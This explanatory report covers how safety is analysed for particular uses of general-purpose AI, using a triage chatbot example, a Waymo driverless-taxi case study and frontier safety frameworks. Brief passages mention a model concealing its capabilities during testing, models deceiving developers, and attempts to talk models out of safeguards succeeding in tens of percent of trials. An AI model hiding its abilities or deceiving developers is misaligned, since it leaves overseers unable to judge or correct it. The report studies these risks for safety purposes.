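# How AI developers analyse safety for particular uses of general-purpose AI

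## What it means to analyse safety for a particular use

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task because its developer (the company that trains it) doesn't fix a single use in advance. The same model may summarise a patient's records for a doctor, talk with a teenager late at night or plan a robot's movements. It can do harm in each of these uses, but the kind of harm and the people harmed usually differ. Use-based analysis examines how safe a system is in one defined use and setting, whereas capability-based analysis examines what a model could do regardless of who uses it or which product it is built into.

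Use-based safety analysis is much older than capability-based analysis. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) trace it to about 1950 in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military systems. Capability-based analysis took shape after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as companies and governments began to worry about what the most advanced models might enable. Some authors call the two kinds "downstream" and "upstream" safety, respectively.

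### One robot in two buildings

To show why the setting matters, McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may have to work very close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on the force it can apply when it touches someone and unusually careful work on the software that moves it. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. The most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

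Neither set of controls would help much in the other building. Switching the robot off for maintenance does not protect a resident who loses her balance beside it, and a force limit that suits frail people may leave a factory robot too weak to lift its parts. Even an analyst who knew the robot's design in full could not say which controls it needs without knowing where it will be used.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment, because that is where the hazards are. Their example is American aviation, where the regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Good general workmanship still matters, but it does not replace studying the specific aircraft.

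A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

### The steps, worked through for a chatbot

Engineers analyse safety in much the same order across industries, though the details differ. They define the use and its limits, find the hazards, trace their causes, set controls, judge the remaining risk, argue the case for release and then keep watching. One use they might analyse is a chatbot that tells patients how soon to seek care, a task doctors call triage. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

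Engineers define the use of a self-driving car by writing down the roads, speeds and weather in which it should work. They call this the operational design domain. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the equivalent might be adults in England who write in English about a new symptom and receive one of four responses (look after yourself at home, see a doctor soon, get urgent care now, or answer a question first). This definition would exclude infants and pregnant women. Naming the country matters because a chatbot can give phone numbers for the wrong one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

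Two obvious hazards are that someone who needs urgent care stays at home, and that someone who could have stayed at home goes to an emergency department. The second is a hazard because crowded departments delay care for everybody else.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, helps a team find less obvious hazards. The team takes one part of a design, notes what it should do, and combines this with guidewords such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to imagine how the part might go wrong. It then looks for the causes of each deviation. University of Idaho's *HAZOP*, a textbook chapter, says the method exists to stir the imagination. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), an international standard, gives guidance on running the sessions.

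Applied to the chatbot's advice, "omission" gives a missed emergency and "other than" gives the Australian phone number. "Too much" describes the reply Hua and colleagues got when they told ChatGPT-5.5 that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. It advised sitting down and sipping water, listed many signs that would justify an ambulance, and only then asked the questions that would have settled what to do. The medical content was relevant, but a dizzy reader would still have struggled to find the next step in it.

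Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works down to the basic failures that could cause it. At each step, analysts split an event into causes, joined by AND if all of them must occur and by OR if any one is enough. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces a tree from Bell Laboratories, where engineers devised the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. In this tree, a hot-water tank bursts only if the relief valve sticks and any one of three parts that should shut off the gas also fails. The relief valve deserves attention first because it appears in every combination of failures that bursts the tank.

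For the chatbot, the top event might be that a person with a medical emergency asks for advice and stays at home. Either the advice was wrong, or it was right and the person did not act on it. The advice could be wrong because the chatbot misjudged the case despite having full information, or because the person left out the decisive symptom and the chatbot failed to ask about it.

There is evidence both that users leave out necessary information and that models often fail to ask for it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Hua and colleagues tested eleven models on cases in which a patient's story comes out in stages. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so in only 33.5% of their responses,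 even with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

An engineer who knew the failure rates of two valves would multiply them to estimate how often both would fail. Here the product would mean little, because the figures come from different models and different patients, and the vaguest patients may also be the ones a chatbot questions worst. People have wrongly assumed independence before, with bad results. Thomas recalls that the Challenger space shuttle had a primary and a backup seal, and that in 1986 low temperature and mechanical pressure helped to make both fail at once.

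Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting with the components. Analysts list the components, the ways each can fail, the causes of each failure and its effect on the whole system. A common variant also grades each failure by severity and probability. Suppose the chatbot has a list of phrases that trigger a fixed emergency message. One failure mode is that a patient writes "my face has gone funny" and no message appears, because the list contains only "facial droop".

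Both methods have a major limitation for AI because they look for failed parts, and many accidents in complex systems involve none. No component broke in the dizziness answer, for example. Thomas stresses that software does exactly what its programmers wrote, so the fault usually lies in what they asked for. The problem is worse with a trained model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and there is no full specification to check it against.

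Thomas's preferred alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw a diagram showing which people or components command which others, and what feedback they get. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for what might cause each of these errors. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) includes human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the possible causes.

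His example is a train door, for which "open" is the right command at a platform but a dangerous one between stations. In the same way, the chatbot's command "get urgent care now" can be missing, needless, or late because the chatbot asks ten questions first. It can also be weakened after it is given. In two of the conversations that Bean's team read, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones once the user supplied more detail. Unsafe commands usually result from a false picture of the situation, which fits triage well because the chatbot has only a written description of the patient.

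Thomas also formalises the method by writing an unsafe command as four items: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command itself, and the context. One entry for the chatbot would be (chatbot, withholds, "get urgent care now", patient reports sudden weakness on one side). Reversing this entry gives the requirement that the chatbot advise urgent care whenever a patient reports this symptom.

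The formal version includes a consistency check. If giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context, no rule can be safe and the design has to change. This happens when a user types "I feel dizzy" and nothing else is known. Sending every such user to hospital would overcrowd emergency departments, but sending none would leave a stroke untreated. The chatbot therefore needs to be able to ask questions first, which is why asking is one of its four permitted responses.

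To control a hazard, engineers first try to remove it altogether. Where that is impossible, they make the harm less likely or less severe (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Turning away questions about infants removes some hazards. Asking required questions before giving any advice, applying a fixed emergency rule outside the model, or having a nurse review doubtful cases would reduce others. Telling the model to be careful is a weak control. The short instruction in Hua's tests improved ten of the eleven models, but the best of them scored only 63.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken actions.

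Controls need measurable targets. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example to follow, a satellite service that detects wildfires. Its two hazards, missing a fire and raising a false alarm, are similar to those of triage. The service must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire's start, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Developers of a triage chatbot could base its targets on figures from a telephone advice line.

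New controls can also create hazards, so developers have to repeat the analysis after adding them. For example, a rule that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital prevents missed heart attacks but also overcrowds the waiting room.

Some risk remains after all controls are in place. Someone with the authority to do so must either accept this residual risk or pay for more protection. British practice is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

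A good part of the chatbot's residual risk is inconsistency. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage advice with physicians', reports that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. In Bean's study, two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

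How much of this is tolerable depends partly on what patients would do otherwise. Bean and colleagues found that people with a chatbot chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better, and not significantly worse, than a control group who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Testing cannot determine whether being about as good as a search engine is good enough for a product that sounds like a doctor, because that is a decision about values.

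**Monitoring after release.** Patients will use the chatbot in ways nobody foresaw, and its model will change. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what they have done about it, and return to the earlier steps when an incident or an update gives them reason to doubt the results.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear regulation adopted the idea in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil regulation followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing regulation after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning was that a regulator can set the goals, but the people who build and run a system know best how to meet them.

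*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of part that make up a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is what establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part people most often leave out.

The chatbot's top claim would be that it is acceptably safe for adults in England who want to know how soon to seek care for a new symptom. The argument is that the analysis found the important hazards and that a control deals with each. Underneath sit smaller claims:

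| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises an emergency once the patient has described one | A fixed rule catches listed warning signs and the model catches others | Real cases that earlier triage got wrong |
| It asks when it knows too little | Required questions come before any advice | Test conversations in which facts emerge in stages, like those of Hua and colleagues |
| People understand the advice and act on it | Each response gives one action in plain words | Trials with members of the public, like that of Bean and colleagues |
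| It seldom sends people to hospital needlessly | False alarms stay at or below the telephone line's rate | A supervised pilot, set against the line's records |
| All this stays true after release | Any change of model triggers a new round of tests | Version records, incident reports and the hazard log |

There is a precedent for the first row. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) took cases of faulty telephone triage from a Swedish inspectorate's files and had seven physicians use a rule-based symptom checker as if they were the patients.

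For the third row, testing the model alone is not enough. In Bean's study, three models working alone from the full written scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the gap, and neither did trials in which another AI played the patient. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, so the size of the gap today is unknown, but claims about people using a model still need to be tested with people. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly calls for tests of autonomous triage to include patients who play down their symptoms or withhold the key fact.

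Hua's staged cases come closer to meeting that demand and use newer models. But an AI model rewrote them from existing medical conversations and consultations, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked the doubtful ones, where a regulator would probably want practising doctors.

Safety cases have critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Done badly, they become mere paperwork, as the review of a fatal 2006 British military air crash showed. The usual proposal is to start the case early so that it can shape the design, because a case written just before launch can only defend decisions already made.

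### Analysing a model before anyone knows its use

This kind of analysis assumes a known use, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually does not know how it will be used. Developers therefore test the model's capabilities by running it on standard tasks and hiring experts to attack it (red teaming). Frontier safety frameworks, which sort risk by capability, rely on such tests.

Some behaviour would be alarming in any product, such as a model concealing what it can do during testing, and a hospital using the model could not discover this itself. Habli and colleagues therefore want safety analysed both for the model in general and for its particular uses. They also observe that capability thresholds tend to assume a setting without stating it. For example, a model can help a novice make a biological weapon only if the novice has hostile aims, access to the model and the means to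 act on its output.

Capability tests cannot show whether the triage chatbot is safe, partly because they look for much larger harms. Feakins and colleagues note that an influential proposal for AI safety cases counts harm as catastrophic at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A missed stroke falls far below that threshold, so a model could pass every such test and still miss strokes. The tests also lack a standard for judging their results. Older industries may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, whereas in the results McDermid and colleagues examined, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of trials. They ask whether this is hopelessly far from acceptable, and answer that it depends on the use.

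The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyse a component before knowing where it will be used. The standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier states assumptions of use, which are the conditions that must hold for the safety claims to be valid, and the car maker checks them against the actual car. General-purpose models seem well suited to this approach.

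McDermid and colleagues doubt this, drawing on a case on which one of them advised. The component was a flat electric motor for electric cars. A customer might fit one to every wheel, or one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with either one motor or two. The same failure has different effects in these layouts. A motor that cuts out at one front wheel may pull the car sideways, whereas the loss of a single motor on the rear axle may just leave it without power. The supplier had to think through every layout, which proved more complex than analysing one real design. The motor had only a handful of possible layouts, far fewer than the possible uses of a language model.

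### Who can do the analysis, and what they can see

In traditional industries, the company that designs a product does most of the safety work, because that work requires access to the design. Outsiders check the work, and they are more independent of the company when the possible harm is greater. With general-purpose AI, up to three organisations each hold part of the knowledge needed for the safety work.

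The developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and when the next version is due. It can also fix a fault for every customer at once. But it does not know the details of each use, such as that a clinic closes at noon on Fridays or that a company uses the model in a triage service for people with poor English. Its understanding of the model is also limited, because nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model reaches its answers.

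The integrator, a company that builds a product or machine around someone else's model, chooses the instructions, the filters, the screen and the intended patients. It is therefore the natural party to analyse the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, for models of this kind, those who build the application must do everything from describing the environment to checking the safety requirements. But the integrator usually cannot inspect the training data or the model's workings. Lee and colleagues add that the model's owner may update it without notice, so that the system in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) describes safety engineers facing components that can be more complex than their established methods were meant to handle.

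Unlike the other two, the deployer, such as a hospital or a health service, knows its patients and staff, hears about the man who stayed at home, and can tell whether nurses really review the doubtful cases or approve them without checking. But it often knows the least about the technology, and may have only the supplier's account of how the product behaves.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to implement its safety requirements. The problem has been the requirements themselves, because engineers missed hazards or handled them badly. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the design did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. Identifying hazards and deciding how to handle them is the part of the work that depends most on knowing the use, so it is the part that a model's developer is least able to do from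 a distance.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could at least give integrators a list of the general ways in which their models fail, for the integrators to interpret. For example, the list might include that a model performs worse in conditions unlike its training data. An integrator of driving software would then ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to matter. McDermid and colleagues present this as a research problem and don't offer a finished method.

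A company that trains a model, builds a health chatbot on it and offers the chatbot directly to the public is developer, integrator and deployer at once. It has the test results, the product design and the users' conversations, and it can carry out every step of the safety analysis itself.

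## Waymo's approval of each new place and condition

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs a driverless taxi service in American cities. Because it builds for a single use, it is a standard of comparison for developers of general-purpose models rather than an example of one. It has published its method in unusual detail, so readers can follow its safety analysis of that use from the first claim to the decision to release.

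### The claim and the hazards

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how car industry standards define safety. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards would make it unacceptable in its context. Because it is difficult to decide how much risk is too much, Waymo writes acceptance criteria for each type of hazard and sets targets for meeting them.

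The claim covers the driverless taxis and their software, along with dispatch, roadside assistance and the remote staff who advise a car in a confusing situation. The safety case did not cover a goods delivery programme that used the same software in 2023, or test drives with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo sorts hazards into three types. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its systems, such as a blind spot caused by the position of a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the cars in a complicated world, such as a malicious stranger getting into one.

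For each hazard, Waymo traces a chain of causes from a triggering condition to the harm. For example, an unusual layout of cones might lead a car to drive into a closed freeway lane. Nobody gets hurt unless a worker or another vehicle is in the way and neither side avoids the collision. Collision counts measure the end of this chain, and Favarò and colleagues call them lagging indicators. A count of cars entering closed lanes measures an earlier link, so it can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

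### Twelve criteria for approval

Waymo applies twelve criteria before it releases a new version of its system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes these criteria, which fall roughly into four groups.

Four of the criteria deal with crashes:

- **Predicted collision risk** compares the crash rate Waymo expects, at each level of severity, with a human rate adjusted to make the comparison fair. The estimate combines real collisions and near misses with simulated ones.
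- **Collision avoidance testing** puts the software through conflicts that other road users start. One benchmark Waymo uses is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, which is a harder standard than the average driver.
- **High severity assessment** covers situations that could cause grave injuries. Waymo also tracks how often its engineers discover new ones, because a steady stream would suggest that many remain unknown.
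- **Vulnerable road users** looks separately at how the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.

Two criteria deal with conduct on the road. For "rules of the road compliance", engineers turn traffic law into requirements they can test. "Impeded progress" sets limits on improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars. The two can conflict, since a car that stays still breaks few rules but blocks the traffic behind it.

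Three criteria cover basic engineering work. "System safety" covers the hazard analysis, including foreseeable misuse. "Cybersecurity" covers how easily an attacker could get in and how much damage would follow. For "verification and validation", engineers check whether the system has passed the tests for each requirement and assess the risk where it has not.

The last three deal with problems as they turn up. Under "conservative severity estimates", engineers judge a software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Under "risk management", any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation gets a deadline and needs explicit review. Under "field safety", Waymo monitors cars in service and may suspend part or all of the service in response.

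Waymo sets targets before each review but leaves them out of the 2025 paper, in which Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo also has no formula for combining the results from its twelve criteria. Senior staff weigh them all together, and no criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo examines sensible things but cannot tell from the paper how good a result has to be.

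Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and who reports on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders considers these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets beforehand, then decides on the release.

The board also decides how the release will happen. It can exclude denser fog from the operational design domain, update only part of the fleet at first, cap the total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less certain. These limits matter because total harm depends on mileage as well as on how well the cars drive.

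According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats the process before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters entirely new areas or introduces a new vehicle platform. Separate reviews check whether the company can support what the new release allows. Favarò and colleagues give the example of expanding from city streets to freeways.

### What clean miles can prove

Before a release, Waymo has to predict how safe its cars will be. Afterwards it can compare the prediction with what happened, but for rare events this takes an enormous number of miles of driving.

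Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of this is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. A record of n miles without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. The same rule works for other rare events and other units of exposure, such as flights or patients.

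Over 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). Vehicles in the US travelled 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo's safety data page. Together these figures give about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below this average.

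Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. If none of its crashes had killed anyone, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national average. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the limit rises to about 1.7, above the average. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

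The national average is a rough benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. It also counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. The company advises against using national averages because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

The 3/n rule also doesn't cover conditions missing from the n miles. Waymo's cities had no appreciable snowfall, so their mileage is weak evidence about driving in snow. For closed freeway lanes, the relevant n is the number of closed lanes the cars have encountered. If they encountered 1,000 and stayed out of them all, the true rate of entering one could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and millions of miles on city streets would not lower that figure.

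Even 1,000 encounters may provide less evidence than they seem to, because the rule assumes that they are independent. Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake at the same roadworks, or all get it right, so a hundred correct passes by one set of cones are weak evidence of how the cars would handle a different layout. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so its accumulated mileage comes from many different versions.

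### The crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow firmer conclusions. By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars were involved in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

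Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

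The comparison includes all drivers, even drunk ones and those in old cars. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used a tougher comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Claims for bodily injury were 90% lower for Waymo than for those cars.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. Waymo's driverless cars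 had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

This supports Waymo's main conclusion, with some limits. The data end in December 2024, exclude freeways and depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

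Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but that is for injury crashes over a longer period. Waymo adjusts for where in the city its cars drive, which is probably another reason for the gap. The IIHS team compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, much of which is probably easier to drive in than the city centre.

Waymo's cars also seem to be better at avoiding hitting others than at avoiding being hit. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

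### The freeway closures

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at Waymo, named construction, police activity and more severe collisions among the different hazards of freeways.

Waymo's cars had also had trouble with cones earlier. In April 2024, six of them got stuck on a closed ramp to Highway 101 in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). One had pulled into a coned-off area because its only other route was the freeway, which it could not yet use without a human driver. Other vehicles, some driven by people, followed it in.

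Two years later the problem occurred on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the cars down inside them. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

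The fix was not enough to prevent similar incidents. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), Wilkins quotes a later recall notice that lists at least eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but Wilkins reports that three more cars entered a closed lane a few days later.

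On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company continued to offer rides on city streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

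Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The first dealt with closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no fix when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. A car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet.

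### What the analysis missed and who noticed

Waymo knew construction zones were a hazard, but it did not anticipate how its cars would behave in them. According to the June filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes led cars into one because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The same thing had happened with school buses. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025, so an update meant to improve the cars may well have introduced the fault. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the control-based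 method Thomas prefers, is meant to find accidents like this, which can happen without any part breaking.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so its crash record would not have revealed the freeway problem. But driving at speed through a lane where people may be working is dangerous even if the lane happens to be empty, so Waymo needs the earlier indicators as well as the crash figures.

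According to Waymo's description of its process, it should have reviewed both the freeway launch and the June software before release. Later events contradicted both decisions, or at least the assumptions about closed lanes behind them. Whether the overall risk was unreasonable is harder to judge. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), while the state saw a recurring pattern. To settle this, an outsider would need to know how many closed lanes the cars had passed correctly and what failure rate Waymo had set as its limit.

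Waymo's monitoring caught problems, often quickly. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after five cars entered Phoenix roadworks, and again the day after the Bay Area incidents in May. When an empty car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company added restrictions the same day. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

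Waymo had less success showing that its fixes worked. The freeway incidents returned within about three months of the June update. NHTSA began investigating violations involving school buses in October 2025 after media reports, and Waymo updated its software that November. A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether that update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

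The 3/n rule helps explain why a fix is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which the car stays out, in varied layouts and with the final software. Engineers can simulate many of these encounters, but only if they think to include the layouts that cause trouble.

Outside pressure also mattered in November. Waymo had already imposed some limits, but it stopped all driverless freeway rides only on the day California acted. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also pointed out that freeways matter commercially because they lead to airports. That gives Waymo a reason to want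 to resume freeway rides quickly.

Approving conditions separately made the response easier. Waymo could stop driving on freeways and continue on city streets because its software already treated the two as different places to drive. It also owns every affected car, so it could update the whole fleet without waiting for customers to bring their cars in.

### Who checks the safety case

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its system is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues acknowledged this concern, including the worry that authors may assemble a case after the fact and include only favourable evidence. They hoped that publishing the method in advance would help counter it.

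According to the fuller account in the 2025 paper, certified safety experts who neither developed nor carry out the approval process write the case. The owners of each method check that its description is accurate, and another reviewer then looks for bias. This should make it harder for a team to approve its own work. But Favarò and colleagues describe the bias reviewer as internal too, so the arrangement protects better against a team's attachment to its methods than against a whole company's wish to expand.

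Published crash data provide a stronger check because researchers, such as those at IIHS, can draw their own conclusions from them. But the data are available only after the cars are on the road, and Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a comparison on freeways. California will now examine evidence before the cars return to its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

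## Frontier safety frameworks, which sort risk by capability

Waymo's safety analysis starts from a particular use, carrying passengers on certain roads in certain weather. The companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models mostly start their formal risk analysis from a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They describe this analysis in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for finding, measuring and controlling their models' most severe risks.

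METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Some also cover manipulation, or models that deceive their developers.

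### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the usual steps in some detail. Staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need for each, which the company calls a critical capability level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level if it would help people with modest resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added lower levels for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

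Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. They try to give it suitable tools and enough computing power, so that they do not underestimate what others could get it to do. They also set alert thresholds to warn them before a model reaches a critical level. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it is clearly more capable, in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier one.

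If a model reaches a capability level, the company relies on two kinds of safeguard. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who holds them may be able to remove the other safeguards. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying who its users are. The company then assesses the risk that remains. For a critical level it also writes a safety case, and an internal governance body has to accept the result before release.

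Context does affect this judgement of residual risk. A small private release may need less protection than a public one. Google DeepMind also considers competing models, since its own release adds little danger if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but standards could fall across the industry if every company follows it.

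A model that reaches none of the levels needs none of these extra steps under the framework. Google DeepMind deems such a model's risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities that the severe scenarios require. That makes sense for weapons, where the danger grows with the model's ability. In many ordinary uses, such as triage, the danger comes from too little ability, so a weaker model will often be more dangerous, though it is more likely to stay below every threshold.

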